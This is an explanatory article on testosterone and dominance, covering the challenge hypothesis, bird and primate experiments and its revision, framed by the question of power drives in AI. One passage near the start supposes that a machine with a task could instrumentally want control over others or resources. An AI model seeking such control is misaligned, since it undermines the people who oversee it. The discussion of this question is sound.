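# Testosterone and dominance: the challenge hypothesis, the dual-hormone hypothesis and what they imply about power drives in AI

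## Testosterone, dominance and the question about machines

Testosterone is a steroid hormone that the testes produce in large amounts and the ovaries, adrenal glands and brain produce in smaller amounts. Biologists have linked it to fighting and rank in many animals, and popular writers often treat it as the source of human ambition. If a hormone drives the human appetite for power, a machine without hormones may lack that appetite, as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have suggested. Whether it would depends on what testosterone does in the animals that have it and on what "power" means.

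### Two hormonal chains

A hormone is a chemical that one part of the body releases into the blood and that changes how cells elsewhere work. It acts only on cells that have a matching receptor, a protein it binds to. Testosterone binds to the androgen receptor, named after the androgens, the group of hormones that act through it. The bound receptor then turns the activity of particular genes up or down. According to Endotext, an online textbook of endocrinology, both sexes have the gene for this receptor, which is on the X chromosome, and tissues all over the body produce the receptor in varying amounts. The level of a hormone in the blood is therefore an incomplete guide to its effect. Kempenaers, Peters and Foerster (2007), in *Sources of individual variation in plasma testosterone levels*, add that the number and sensitivity of receptors may differ between individuals, and that the number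 can change within one individual.

In men, testosterone production starts in the brain. The hypothalamus, a small region at the brain's base, releases pulses of gonadotropin-releasing hormone (GnRH) into blood vessels that lead directly to the pituitary gland just below. The pituitary then releases pulses of luteinising hormone (LH), roughly one every 60 to 90 minutes. LH travels through the bloodstream to the testes, where about 500 million Leydig cells convert cholesterol into testosterone, producing about 3 to 10 milligrams a day. Testosterone then acts on the hypothalamus and pituitary to make GnRH pulses less frequent and LH pulses weaker, so high levels tend to fall, a process called negative feedback. Women have roughly a twentieth of the male concentration. About half of it comes directly from the ovaries, and the other half comes from weaker adrenal hormones that other tissues convert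 into testosterone.

The chain begins in the brain, so what an animal perceives can alter its hormones. *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain* (Oliveira and Oliveira, 2014) describes experiments in which subordinate cichlid fish got a chance to rise in rank. They quickly took on the colours and aggression of dominant fish, and their GnRH, pituitary hormones and androgens rose in sequence. Hormones and behaviour influence each other, which complicates nearly every study of the subject.

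Cortisol, the main human stress hormone, comes from a parallel chain. The hypothalamus releases corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH), the pituitary responds with adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH), and ACTH stimulates the outer layer of the adrenal glands to make cortisol. This chain also has negative feedback, since cortisol inhibits the release of both CRH and ACTH, according to the medical reference work StatPearls. Cortisol peaks around waking and is lowest at night. Stress may raise its secretion ten- to twelvefold, according to a review of stress and aggression by Mbiydzenyuy and Qulu (2024). The same review reports that cortisol and related hormones inhibit GnRH in the hypothalamus and LH in the pituitary, and also act directly on the testes to reduce testosterone output. This is one reason later researchers began to measure cortisol and testosterone together.

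### Organising and activating effects

The same hormone can have permanent organising effects during a sensitive period of early development and reversible activating effects in adulthood.

The distinction goes back to a 1959 experiment by Charles Phoenix, Robert Goy, Arnold Gerall and William Young, which *The organizational-activational hypothesis as the foundation for a unified theory* (Arnold, 2009) describes in detail. They injected pregnant guinea pigs with testosterone and studied the mating behaviour of the offspring as adults. They removed the offspring's ovaries or testes before puberty, then gave treated and untreated animals the same hormones before each adult test. Females exposed to extra testosterone in the womb mounted other females more than control females did, and less often adopted lordosis, the posture with which a female accepts a male. Since all the females had the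 same hormones in their blood during the tests, the difference had to come from before birth. Giving females testosterone after birth or in adulthood produced no such lasting change.

Later work has made the distinction slightly less sharp. Puberty may be a second organising period, and according to Arnold, nobody has shown that the two kinds of effect depend on different cellular mechanisms. Still, the distinction limits what researchers can learn from experiments on people. Giving adult volunteers testosterone tests only its activating effects. Any effects the hormone had on their brains before birth or in adolescence are already present, in the placebo group as well as the treated group.

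### Aggression, rank and the wish for power

Writers on testosterone often switch between aggression, dominance and ambition without distinguishing them, which causes much of the confusion. *Novel mechanisms for neuroendocrine regulation of aggression* (Soma, Scotti and colleagues, 2008) repeats the traditional definition of aggression as overt behaviour with the intention of inflicting physical damage on another individual. A bird that flies at a crow beside its nest is plainly aggressive, but it may hold no rank over any other bird, and driving off the crow does not give it one. Plumier (2024) accordingly lists parental and antipredator aggression separately from the aggression that establishes dominance.

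Dominance is priority over others that an individual gains by force, threat or assertiveness. Researchers infer it in animals when one of a pair consistently wins their encounters and the other eventually gives way without a fight, so a settled hierarchy may go for some time with very little violence. Smit (2024) compared hierarchies in 42 groups from 25 species and found that ranks inferred from peaceful yielding often matched ranks inferred from fights with a clear winner. Mazur and Booth (1998), in *Testosterone and dominance in men*, also distinguish dominance from aggression in people. They describe dominant behaviour as an attempt to raise one's status over others, and note that men often do this without any apparent intent to harm.

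Prestige is rank that others grant freely because they admire a person's skill or knowledge. A scientist whose colleagues read everything she writes and copy her methods has high prestige, even if she commands nobody. Status-seeking is the wish for higher rank, whether through dominance or prestige. Hamilton (2014) gives the usual explanation, which is that higher rank brings better access to money, food and sexual partners, more power over subordinates, and often better health, although it can also be stressful.

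A power drive is a motive to gain control over others or over resources, whether as an end in itself or as a means. Suppose an official seeks a ministry because only the minister can get a clean-water law passed. She is seeking power, even though she may threaten no one and care little for applause. Her goal is instrumental, meaning that she wants it because it helps her achieve another goal. Even if we proved that testosterone makes men more aggressive or fonder of dominance, we would still not know whether she needs the hormone to want the ministry. Any inference from hormones to machines has to account for her case, because a machine with a task to complete could have the same reason to want control.

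### Berthold's cockerels

Castrating a bull makes it less dangerous. In 1849 Arnold Berthold, a physiologist at Göttingen, showed that the testes cause a similar difference in cockerels. He used six birds, according to Marc Klein's biographical entry *Berthold, Arnold Adolphe*. The castrated birds did not crow, try to mate or fight other males aggressively. When Berthold placed a testis among the intestines of castrated birds, they crowed, mated and fought like normal males. In the translation that Rogol (2024) quotes in *Historic Tidbit*, these birds remained male in their "fighting spirit" as well as in voice and comb.

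When Berthold dissected the birds, he found that new blood vessels had grown into the grafts. The transplanted testes had lost their original nerves, so he concluded that they must act through the blood on the whole body, including the nervous system. Almost nobody took notice until the first decade of the twentieth century.

Berthold's design is persuasive because pain or general weakness might explain why a bird stops fighting after surgery, but not why a graft brings the fighting back. Later experimenters replaced the graft with the hormone itself. Archer and Carré, in *Testosterone and Aggression*, credit Beeman's 1947 use of this method with showing that testosterone is responsible for territorial aggression in house mice. Trainor, Sisk and Nelson judge that such studies showed a clear role for androgens in many species, with some exceptions.

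### Reading the numbers

Psychologists studying humans could not remove testes, so they measured testosterone in blood, and later in saliva, and tested whether men with more of it scored higher on hostility or aggression.

Researchers report the strength of the association as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Persky, Smith and Basu published the first such study in 1971 and found an association between hostility and the rate of testosterone production in a small sample of young men. Many others followed, and Archer and Carré give the overall result of 42 studies as r = 0.08, which corresponds to well under 1% of the variation.

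When a relation is that weak, studies can seem to contradict one another just because their samples are small. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 studies. If a study of 20 men finds r = 0.5, which would link a quarter of the variation in hostility to testosterone, the standard formula gives an interval from 0.07 to 0.77, so the result is compatible with almost any positive relation. In a study that small, only a correlation above about 0.44 is statistically significant, so any significant positive correlation it finds will be large. If the true correlation is 0.08, a typical study of 200 men will produce an interval from about −0.06 to 0.22, which includes zero, and the researchers will report no association. Detecting a correlation that small four times out of five takes about 1,200 people.

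Experiments usually report the difference between groups as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). If men on testosterone average 52 points on a scale of competitiveness, men on placebo average 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then d = 0.2. By Cohen's rough labels, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If we pick one man at random from each group, the man on testosterone will score higher about 56 times in 100. With 100 men in each group, the confidence interval runs from −0.08 to 0.48, which includes both no effect and a nearly medium one. With 500 in each, it runs from 0.08 to 0.32.

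Preregistration is another safeguard to look for. A researcher who compares two groups on twenty unrelated measures has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the hormone does nothing. If the researcher publishes the hypotheses and planned analyses before examining the data, readers can tell a prediction from a chance finding.

### Why the correlations disagreed

Larger samples would not have solved every problem, because correlational studies compare animals that all have working testes, whereas castration experiments compare animals that have testosterone with animals that have very little. Above some sufficient level, extra testosterone may make no difference, and Kempenaers and colleagues found only limited evidence that effects grow with the dose.

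A single blood sample is also a poor measure of an individual. The same researchers found a 200-fold gap between the highest and lowest testosterone levels among breeding male blue tits in Vienna, though the birds did not obviously differ in status. In men, the level peaks in the morning and falls by mid-afternoon, so doctors normally take morning samples on at least two days.

The link between testosterone and aggression also varies with the season. Male song sparrows defend territories in autumn, when their testes have shrunk and their blood contains hardly any testosterone, and Soma and colleagues report that castration at that time of year does not reduce their territorial aggression. A scientist who studied only sparrows in autumn would reach the opposite conclusion about the hormone from one who studied only cockerels.

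The most awkward finding, reported by Wingfield (2005) in *A continuing saga*, was that in virtually all cases where an intruder provokes a rise in testosterone, the rise comes after the resident has begun to fight. The rise therefore cannot have started the fight, and a correlation between testosterone and aggression may reflect the effect of fighting on testosterone. Archer and Carré raise the same difficulty for people, since repeated success in aggressive contests could raise aggressive men's testosterone over time. Wingfield and three colleagues had offered a possible explanation in 1990, when they proposed that testosterone and aggression are linked only while the social order is unstable or a rival is challenging.

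## What the challenge hypothesis says

During the 1970s and 1980s, biologists learned to catch a wild bird, take a small blood sample from its wing and release it quickly, so they could track its hormones through a whole breeding season. By 1990 they had testosterone profiles for free-living males of more than 20 species. In some species testosterone peaked for a few weeks in spring and then fell sharply, while in others it stayed high for much of the season. Captive males usually had less testosterone than wild males of the same species.

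Wingfield, Hegner and colleagues (1990) proposed in *The "Challenge Hypothesis"* that testosterone tracks aggression mainly when rank or territory is unstable, for instance while males are setting up territories or when a newcomer tries to take one. They also proposed that such contests raise testosterone, as does the presence of fertile females. In a settled neighbourhood, then, a male's testosterone should be a poor guide to how aggressive he is. This would account for some of the contradictory correlations in earlier research, since a study of birds still fighting over boundaries and a study of birds with quiet neighbours could find different correlations without either being wrong.

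### Levels A, B and C

The hypothesis distinguishes the testosterone a male needs to breed from the extra testosterone he produces when he competes. *Distinguishing seasonal androgen responses from male-male androgen responsiveness* (Goymann, Landys and Wingfield, 2007) describes the three levels used in the 1990 paper. Level A is the small amount the testes secrete outside the breeding season, which probably maintains feedback to the brain. Level B is the breeding baseline, which males reach each spring in response to cues such as lengthening days. It is enough for them to make sperm, develop some of their sexual features and perform reproductive behaviour. Level C is the maximum a male reaches when rivals or receptive females stimulate him.

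The rise from A to B happens every year. The rise from B to C doesn't always happen, and its size and duration depend mostly on what the male encounters. Song sparrows show why biologists thought level B was enough for breeding. A pair may produce up to four clutches in one season, but the male's testosterone stays low after the first.

To compare species, the 1990 paper introduced a measure of androgen responsiveness, R:

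R = (C − A) / (B − A)

The numerator is the full rise from the non-breeding level to the maximum, and the denominator is the part of that rise that breeding requires. A hypothetical male with 0.1 nanograms of testosterone per millilitre of blood plasma in winter, 1 at the breeding baseline and 4 at his peak would have an R of 3.9 / 0.9, or about 4.3. Level A is often too low to detect, so researchers usually leave it out and divide C by B, which here gives 4. An R of 1 would mean that his testosterone never rises above the breeding baseline.

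A second male with the same winter level and the same peak, but a baseline of 3, has an R of 3.9 / 2.9, or about 1.3. He has more testosterone than the first male for most of the season and may well fight more, but his level has little room to rise. A high R therefore identifies a male whose testosterone changes a lot with circumstances, not necessarily an aggressive one. The accuracy of R also depends on the estimate of C, which researchers normally took from average levels at different points in the season, so a bird's true maximum could be higher.

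### The trade-off between competing and caring

According to the 1990 paper, males do not stay at level C all season, even if extra testosterone helps them compete, because high testosterone interferes with fatherhood. A male whose chicks need him should therefore raise his testosterone only when competing is worthwhile.

Biologists tested this by implanting a short silicone tube of crystalline testosterone under a male's skin. The hormone seeped out for weeks and kept his testosterone at its spring peak long after it would otherwise have dropped. Control males got an empty tube.

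The first striking result was that extra testosterone benefited males. In *Androgens and Mating Systems* (1984), Wingfield reported implanting testosterone in eight male song sparrows in New York State as they were establishing territories. Song sparrows are normally monogamous, and each of the eight control males had one mate. Of the eight implanted males, six had two mates and one had three. The implanted males' territories averaged 2,955 square metres, about twice the size of the controls'. In white-crowned sparrows, which are also normally monogamous, eight implanted males averaged 1.88 mates, while each of nine controls had one.

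The implanted song sparrows had less body fat than controls, but they had no more corticosterone, the main stress hormone in birds. Four of the eight returned the next year, compared with three of the eight controls, though the experiment had too few birds to detect a moderate difference in survival. Wingfield thought the limit on how many chicks a male can feed was a more likely obstacle to polygyny (one male mating with several females). He cited a 1980 experiment in which Bengt Silverin gave testosterone to male pied flycatchers with young in the nest. The treated males spent most of their time singing and patrolling and failed to feed their chicks, and their breeding success fell sharply.

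Hegner and Wingfield (1987), in *Effects of Experimental Manipulation of Testosterone Levels on Parental Investment*, measured the same drawback in house sparrows nesting in boxes on New York farms. They implanted 29 males when their chicks were four to six days old. Ten males got testosterone, nine got an empty tube as a control, and ten got flutamide, a drug that blocks the androgen receptor and so cancels much of the hormone's effect. House sparrow fathers normally feed their chicks about as often as the mothers do for the first nine days or so, then cut back and return to defending the nest site. When the chicks were 11 to 14 days old, the control males made 1.1 feeding visits per chick per hour, the males with testosterone made 0.2, and the males on flutamide made 3.2.

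The mates of the testosterone-treated males did extra work while the chicks were small, but on average 37% of the chicks in these nests still starved, compared with 2% in the control nests. In the first brood, the testosterone group raised 1.9 chicks per nest that were heavy enough to have a good chance of surviving, while the controls raised 3.9. In the second brood, half the treated males lost every chick. The treated males' blood testosterone was high but within the range of natural peaks, so an unnaturally large dose cannot explain the result.

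The males on flutamide mated normally, and only one of the ten lost his nest box, compared with one of the nine controls. A male that already has a nest site and a mate can apparently keep both without much help from testosterone. Hegner and Wingfield suggested that he might still need it to win a site or to defend one against a serious challenger. They also noted that they did not know whether these attentive fathers had guarded their mates well enough to have sired the chicks they were feeding.

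In other species, the same neglect did less harm to males' reproductive success. *Testosterone and Avian Life Histories* (Ketterson, Nolan and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment on dark-eyed juncos, small monogamous songbirds, in the mountains of Virginia. The team gave males implants, using a coin toss to decide which males got testosterone, and the nest observers did not know which males had it. In the last third of the ten-day observation period, treated males made 23% of their pair's feeding trips, while control males made 47%. But the females made up the whole shortfall, and at ten days old their chicks weighed as much as the controls' chicks. The team compared nine possible signs of reproductive success, including survival, and found no significant difference in any.

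This result slightly weakens the case that extra testosterone is generally harmful. The researchers took the chicks from the nest at ten days and reared them by hand, so the study didn't cover the period after chicks leave the nest, when their earlier work had shown that a female junco without a mate has the most trouble. Their sample was also too small to find subtle effects. They calculated that they had a 12% chance of detecting a weak link between the implants and the males' return the following year.

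Other experiments gave evidence that high testosterone can shorten a male's life. Dufty (1989), in *Testosterone and survival*, kept testosterone in wild male brown-headed cowbirds at peak breeding levels well past the normal time. Fewer of them than of the controls returned the next year, and he attributed the losses to wounds from extra fighting. Mountain spiny lizards with testosterone implants also died at a higher rate than controls. In juncos, the timing seems to matter. In the Virginia study, where the implants came out in summer, 69% of the 32 treated males returned the following year, compared with 52% of the controls. That difference could easily be chance. Juncos that carried implants through the winter failed to moult, and fewer of them returned.

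### What the trade-off predicts

The best testosterone pattern for a male depends on how much his chicks need him and how long the competition lasts. A monogamous male that feeds his young should reach level C while he establishes his territory, when a rival challenges him and when his mate is fertile. He should be back near level B by the time the chicks hatch. His R should be high because his peak is far above his baseline.

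A polygynous male that gives no care has no parental behavior for high testosterone to disrupt. Rivals and receptive females keep arriving, so his testosterone should stay close to level C throughout the breeding season. His R should be low, like that of the second invented male above, even though he competes more than the monogamous father, because testosterone that is always near its maximum has little room to rise. Polygynous males that do help at the nest should fall between these two patterns.

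Other birds hardly compete for territories or mates. Goymann and colleagues note that high testosterone is virtually absent in western gulls and in seabirds that keep the same partner for years. These males still breed successfully, which fits the idea that testosterone peaks in other species serve competition and are not needed for reproduction.

### Evidence from sparrows and blackbirds

Much of the early evidence came from song sparrows. To test whether a rival raises testosterone, Wingfield used a simulated territorial intrusion. He placed a live decoy in a resident male's territory, played recorded song, and then caught the resident and took blood. Wingfield reports that testosterone rose within 10 to 30 minutes, and that the decoy and song together worked better than either alone. In captive song sparrows, a male house sparrow produced no rise, so the birds were responding to a rival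 of their own species and not just to a disturbance.

The 1990 paper proposed that the rise in testosterone, which begins after a fight has started, keeps aggression going, especially against an intruder that will not leave. Wingfield later tested this by removing the decoy and watching the resident. In spring, males whose testosterone had risen kept singing, patrolling and attacking other birds for 24 hours. In autumn, when an intrusion does not raise testosterone, males fought just as readily but stopped singing and patrolling within minutes of the decoy's removal. Testosterone implants restored the persistence.

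Red-winged blackbirds offered a test of the prediction for polygynous males. A male may have up to 20 nests on his territory, and the females do almost all the feeding of the young. Beletsky, Orians and Wingfield (1989), in *Relationships of Steroid Hormones and Polygyny to Territorial Status*, took 354 blood samples from males at a wildlife refuge in Washington State between February and June 1987. Testosterone rose in the first week of April, as nesting began, and stayed high for about five weeks. The males did not have the separate early peak that monogamous songbirds have when they set up territories, perhaps because the blackbirds wintered nearby and visited their territories regularly.

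Males with territories generally had more testosterone than adult males without them, known as floaters. One-year-old floaters, which seldom challenged others, had the least. A few males fed young, mostly late in the season. The team took blood from three of them while they were feeding, and all three had less than 0.2 nanograms per millilitre, whereas April averages for territory owners were between 2 and 4. Three birds are too few to establish much, but their low levels match those in the house sparrows.

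Two of the blackbird results show how hard it is to infer cause from blood samples. Among 12 males with complete breeding records, those with more testosterone in early April later fledged more young (r = 0.55). Beletsky and colleagues could not tell whether high testosterone had helped these males succeed or whether they held the best territories and so faced the most challenges. By mid-May, testosterone had fallen back to its level before the females arrived, even though females started about a third of the season's nests in the last three weeks of May. The researchers pointed out that floaters were intruding less by then, which would fit the hypothesis, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

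Pied flycatchers allow a comparison within one species, because some males have one mate and others have two. Males with one mate showed the usual monogamous pattern. In males with two, testosterone stayed high until the second female was sitting on her eggs and was no longer fertile. Differences between species cannot explain this contrast, although males that obtain two mates may differ in other ways from those with one.

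### The comparison across species

The 1990 paper compared such profiles from monogamous, polygynous and polyandrous species (in polyandry, one female mates with several males). The researchers scored the males of each species from 1 to 3 for aggression, according to how much of the breeding season they spent fighting, and 1 or 2 for parental care. They then divided the aggression score by the care score and compared this ratio with R. The ratio ranges from 0.5, for males that fight briefly and then feed their young, to 3, for males that fight all season and provide little or no care.

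As the trade-off predicts, species with a lower ratio tended to have a higher R. Goymann and colleagues found the same pattern in 2007 when they repeated the analysis with the same scoring.

These scores are crude, and the species are not independent pieces of evidence. Two closely related sparrow species may share both a mating system and a hormone profile because their common ancestor had them. When other researchers corrected for shared ancestry in a larger sample in 2003, most of the pattern remained, but the effect of paternal care disappeared.

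### Separating the claims

Writers who say that research supports the challenge hypothesis may mean that testosterone causes aggression, that a challenge raises testosterone, or that a species' mating system predicts how testosterone changes over its breeding season. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be true even if the others were false.

To test whether testosterone causes aggression, a researcher has to change the hormone level and watch the behaviour, as Berthold did with cockerels and Wingfield with sparrows. The challenge hypothesis requires only that testosterone above the breeding baseline makes males fight more often, harder or for longer when something is at stake. It does not imply that a male with more testosterone will go looking for a fight, or that a male without the extra hormone will give up his territory.

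Testing the claim that a challenge raises testosterone requires the opposite experiment, in which the researcher changes the social situation and measures the hormone, as in the song sparrow intrusions. But a rise in testosterone does not show that the hormone affects behaviour. The rise could be a by-product of fighting, or it could prepare the male for something else, such as mating.

The cause is hardest to identify for the claim about mating systems, which rests on comparisons between species. Polygynous males meet more rivals than monogamous males do, but they also spend more weeks near receptive females, which can raise testosterone too. In a 1983 experiment that Goymann and colleagues describe, male white-crowned sparrows had about twice as much testosterone when their mates carried implants of oestradiol, a hormone that makes females receptive. *Harem-holding males do not rise to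 the challenge*, a study of wild gelada monkeys, adds that better food and body condition could also produce a seasonal peak in testosterone. It criticises the original hypothesis for not distinguishing a rise that prepares males for challenges from a rise in response to them.

A recent comparison of two Arctic shorebirds shows that one of the hypothesis's claims can hold when another does not. Male pectoral sandpipers are polygynous and leave all the care to females, while male red phalaropes raise the young alone. *Sex differences in testosterone and hematocrit levels reflect mating system differences* (2025) reports that the sandpipers had higher baseline testosterone, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers injected GnRH, the brain hormone that starts the chain leading to testosterone, levels rose strongly in males of both species. The size of the increase did not differ between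 them, so the capacity to respond did not vary with mating system. Goymann and colleagues had already found in 2007 that in some birds testosterone climbs steeply in spring but does not rise when a rival enters the territory.

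## How the challenge hypothesis has fared in animals

Hirschenhauser, Winkler and Oliveira (2003) corrected the 1990 comparison for shared ancestry in *Comparative analysis of male androgen responsiveness to social environment in birds*. They used seasonal records from 84 species and the original measure of responsiveness. At first they found all the expected patterns, with responsiveness varying by mating system, how much the males fought and how much they cared for their young.

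After the correction, the links with mating system and aggression remained strong, but the link with paternal care disappeared. This weakened the hypothesis, because the conflict between competing and caring was the 1990 paper's main reason for expecting testosterone to fall once chicks hatch. In a subset of 32 passerines (songbirds and their relatives), incubation was the only form of care that might have mattered, and whether a male fed his chicks explained none of the variation.

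That result is compatible with the experiment in which house sparrows with testosterone implants let their chicks starve. An implant can disrupt feeding in one species even if feeding duties did not cause the differences between species. The disruption also does not occur in every bird. Goymann and colleagues cite several experiments from 2000 to 2005 in which extra testosterone did not disrupt fathers' care. One proposed explanation is that males become insensitive to the hormone where a nest would fail without their help.

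*Social modulation of androgens in male vertebrates* (Hirschenhauser and Oliveira, 2006) extended the test to every vertebrate species with published data, using meta-analysis to combine the results of many studies on a common scale. The androgen response to sexual behaviour depended on whether males of the species cared for young, and the response to parental behaviour depended on the mating system. But neither mating system nor parental care predicted how strongly androgens responded to fights, the case for which the hypothesis was named. Fights may still raise androgens in many of these animals, but the trade-off did not explain which animals respond most.

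### Separating the season from the rival

Most of the favourable evidence came from seasonal profiles, which can show when testosterone is high but not whether rivals made it rise. In 2007 Goymann, Landys and Wingfield (the lead author of the original paper) proposed two separate measures. The seasonal androgen response is the old ratio of level C to level B. Male-to-male responsiveness is the level in males caught after a simulated territorial intrusion divided by the level in unchallenged males.

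In blue tits, the seasonal change in testosterone is a poor guide to how males respond to rivals. A male's testosterone is undetectable outside the breeding season. It averages 5.4 nanograms per millilitre of blood plasma while his mate is laying and 0.6 while the pair are raising chicks. His seasonal response is therefore 5.4 / 0.6 = 9, which researchers using the 1990 method would have taken as a sign of strong sensitivity to rivals. But his testosterone falls when a caged decoy male is placed in his territory, so his male-to-male responsiveness is below 1. Great tits show a similar drop.

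Goymann and colleagues then gathered all the data they knew of on testosterone in breeding birds during territorial contests. Across these species, the seasonal measure of responsiveness did not correlate significantly with the response to a rival (rank correlation 0.16). When the team used the response to a rival instead of the seasonal measure, the 1990 link between responsiveness and the balance of aggression and care disappeared.

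The number of broods a species raises in a year did seem to matter. Single-brooded species had larger seasonal rises in testosterone and smaller responses to rivals than multiple-brooded species. On average, an intrusion raised testosterone significantly in multiple-brooded birds but had an effect close to zero in single-brooded birds. Among the single-brooded species, those with a larger seasonal ratio also had a larger response to rivals (r = 0.84), but this correlation deserves little weight because it disappeared when the researchers used standardised effect sizes instead of ratios.

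The proposed explanation is that where summers are short, most pairs nest at about the same time and raise one brood. Once the eggs are laid, few fertile females remain to compete for, so a father gains more by feeding his chicks than by raising his testosterone each time another male appears. In such species, testosterone might prepare males to fight at the start of the season without rising again for each fight.

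The sample was too small for the researchers to correct for shared ancestry, so this pattern has the same weakness as the 1990 one. The field tests also varied widely. Spotted antbirds showed a change in testosterone only after two hours of recorded song, while some of the species that failed to respond had heard an intruder for just ten minutes. Song sparrows responded only to a live decoy combined with song, whereas a silent decoy was enough to lower testosterone in blue tits. In dark-eyed juncos, testosterone rose when a live decoy accompanied the song. Later researchers played song alone to two junco populations, with breeding seasons of 6 to 8 weeks and 14 to 16 weeks, and the males defended their territories vigorously without any detectable rise in testosterone. Kempenaers and colleagues argued that other sources of variation in a bird's testosterone could explain the mixed results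 without reference to brood number.

### The black redstart experiments

A better test of the brood idea would compare populations of one species under the same procedure. Black redstarts, small territorial songbirds in which both parents care for the young, allow this comparison because they usually raise one brood a year high in the Alps and two or more at lower altitudes. In *Territorial behaviour and testosterone in male black redstarts (Phoenicurus ochruros)*, Apfelbeck (2012) reports an experiment she and Goymann carried out on 107 males, some from Upper Bavaria at 500 to 600 metres and others from the South Tyrolean Alps at 1,800 to 2,500 metres.

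Researchers put a stuffed male redstart in the middle of a territory, played redstart song and recorded the owner's behaviour for ten minutes. Then they opened traps and kept the song going until they caught him, after about 35 minutes on average. They caught control males either while the birds were foraging or within ten minutes of starting the song, before testosterone would have had time to rise.

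The owners approached and threatened the decoy, and some attacked it, but their testosterone was no higher than that of the controls. The difference between the groups was d = −0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.40), which rules out a large rise but not a small one. The Bavarian birds, which should have responded if brood number were the explanation, showed no larger response than the alpine birds. Eleven owners also faced a real male that joined the contest, and their testosterone was no higher than that of the controls either.

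Until then, biologists could explain such failures by supposing that the males' testosterone was already at its maximum. Apfelbeck and Goymann tested this by injecting the birds with GnRH and taking a second blood sample 30 minutes later. Testosterone rose strongly (d = 1.1) in the same males whose levels had not risen in response to the intruder. The redstart was the first species in which anyone had shown that unresponsive males could produce more testosterone.

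Among challenged males, those caught later in the intrusion had less testosterone, except for the 12 that attacked the decoy, whose levels stayed high. This partly favours the older view, since attacking may have kept their testosterone up. But Apfelbeck suggests that bold males may have more testosterone in every situation, and since each bird gave only one blood sample before the injection, the data cannot separate the two explanations.

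Testosterone still did not rise when Apfelbeck's group repeated the intrusions on the same redstarts, although the males defended more strongly each time. The group ran this test because one encounter might have been too little. California mice, which are small monogamous rodents, show a rise only after they have won several fights.

Another experiment recreated the conditions in which the 1990 paper most clearly predicted high testosterone. In *Experimental induction of social instability during early breeding does not alter testosterone*, Villavicencio, Apfelbeck and Goymann (2013) removed territory owners early in the breeding season, and newcomers and neighbours took over the vacant ground. The replacement males, their neighbours and males in undisturbed areas all had similar testosterone levels. GnRH raised testosterone in all three groups, so these birds too were able to produce more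 of it.

Villavicencio and colleagues report that, like redstarts, about two-thirds of the bird species tested by 2013 did not show the predicted rise in testosterone after a simulated intrusion. Song sparrows, which supplied much of the early evidence, did show it, so biologists might never have proposed that rivals raise testosterone if they had started with redstarts.

### Challenge hypothesis 2.0

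Testosterone peaks in spring in most of these birds. If rivals do not cause this peak, fertile females are an obvious candidate, but seasonal testosterone profiles can seldom separate their effect from that of rivals.

In red-winged blackbirds, the effects of rivals and receptive females can be roughly separated. Goymann and colleagues calculated that a rival slightly lowers a male's testosterone, whereas the presence of receptive females late in the season has an effect about as large as the whole seasonal rise. Observations of redstarts also suggest that receptive females matter more than rivals. In the Bavarian population, testosterone peaked while males were feeding their first brood, when there was little open fighting but many females had already started a second clutch.

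In some animals, testosterone can rise without a rival or a female. Male European starlings showed similar rises whether researchers gave them a nest box with a male competitor, a nest box with a female, or only a nest box. For a bird that nests in cavities, a good hole may signal that breeding is possible. Male Siberian stonechats caged alone, unable to see any other stonechat, had more testosterone than wild males, whose levels were often undetectable even while they were establishing territories. Goymann and colleagues suggested that in some species company suppresses testosterone, so that a male reaches his maximum only when others leave him alone. The 1990 paper had instead attributed that maximum, level C, to social stimulation.

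Goymann, Moore and Oliveira (2019) used this evidence to revise the hypothesis in *Challenge Hypothesis 2.0*. They kept the idea that androgens govern the trade-off between mating and parenting, but proposed that rapid changes in androgen levels depend more on contact with females than on contact with rivals. On this view, a male's androgen levels should rise more when he meets a fertile female than when he meets an intruder, and males of a species can fight fiercely over territory with little change in testosterone.

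They judged that existing evidence from birds supported their predictions, but they had built the revision to fit much of that evidence, so new tests count for more. In one such test, male white-shouldered fairywrens, small songbirds of New Guinea, had a larger rise in androgens during courtship than during a territorial challenge. The revised theory predicts this result, though it comes from a single species. The revision also doesn't obviously explain why the starlings' testosterone rose at the sight of a box.

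### Mammals, fish and birds on migration

Outside birds, the original idea has done better in several well-studied animals, some of which Geniole and Carré (2018) list. In cichlid fish, testosterone and a related androgen, 11-ketotestosterone, rise when a male expects an intruder and even when he only watches two other fish fight. In California mice, testosterone rises after a male defeats an intruder, and giving males testosterone makes them more aggressive afterwards, which suggests that the rise has a function. Male chimpanzees produce more testosterone and compete more when a female who has already given birth is ovulating, but not when the ovulating female has never given birth. The chimpanzee case could support either version of the theory, because the males encounter the fertile female and the competition at the same time.

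Wild geladas, grass-eating monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, provide a more detailed test. A leader male lives with up to 12 females, and a bachelor normally gains access to females by defeating a leader and taking his place. Most takeovers happen between February and June. *Harem-holding males do not rise to the challenge* is based on six years of observation in the Simien Mountains. The researchers measured the breakdown products of testosterone in 2,730 dung samples from 133 males, and had hormone data from 30 takeovers.

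Gelada leaders had relatively low testosterone during the takeover season, while bachelors' testosterone rose. If males raise their testosterone to prepare for competition, leaders should have had high levels then, because they had most to lose. In the week of an actual takeover, however, each contestant had higher testosterone than in his previous three months. Geladas therefore show the reverse of the blue tit pattern, in that a leader's testosterone rises when he faces a rival but not in the season when rivals are most likely to come.

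*Harem-holding males do not rise to the challenge* suggests food shortage as a possible reason. The takeover season falls at the end of the dry months, when the monkeys have least to eat, and leaders also spend energy guarding females. Leaders' testosterone tended to be higher in wetter periods, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.14), and bachelors' showed no significant link with rain. The explanation remains a guess because nobody had yet measured the leaders' energy reserves directly.

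The takeovers also bear on the revised theory, because a fight seems to raise testosterone in geladas even if it does not in redstarts. A victorious bachelor gains females in the same week that he fights, so his rise in testosterone could be a response to them. But the defeated leader had just lost control of those females, and his testosterone rose about as much as the winner's, which contact with new females cannot explain.

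In samples from before the takeovers, bachelors that went on to win a harem within three months already had more testosterone than other bachelors, but a leader's level did not predict whether he would lose his harem. High testosterone may have pushed some bachelors to attack, or it may equally have been a sign of young, well-fed males that would have won anyway. Dung samples cannot distinguish between these explanations.

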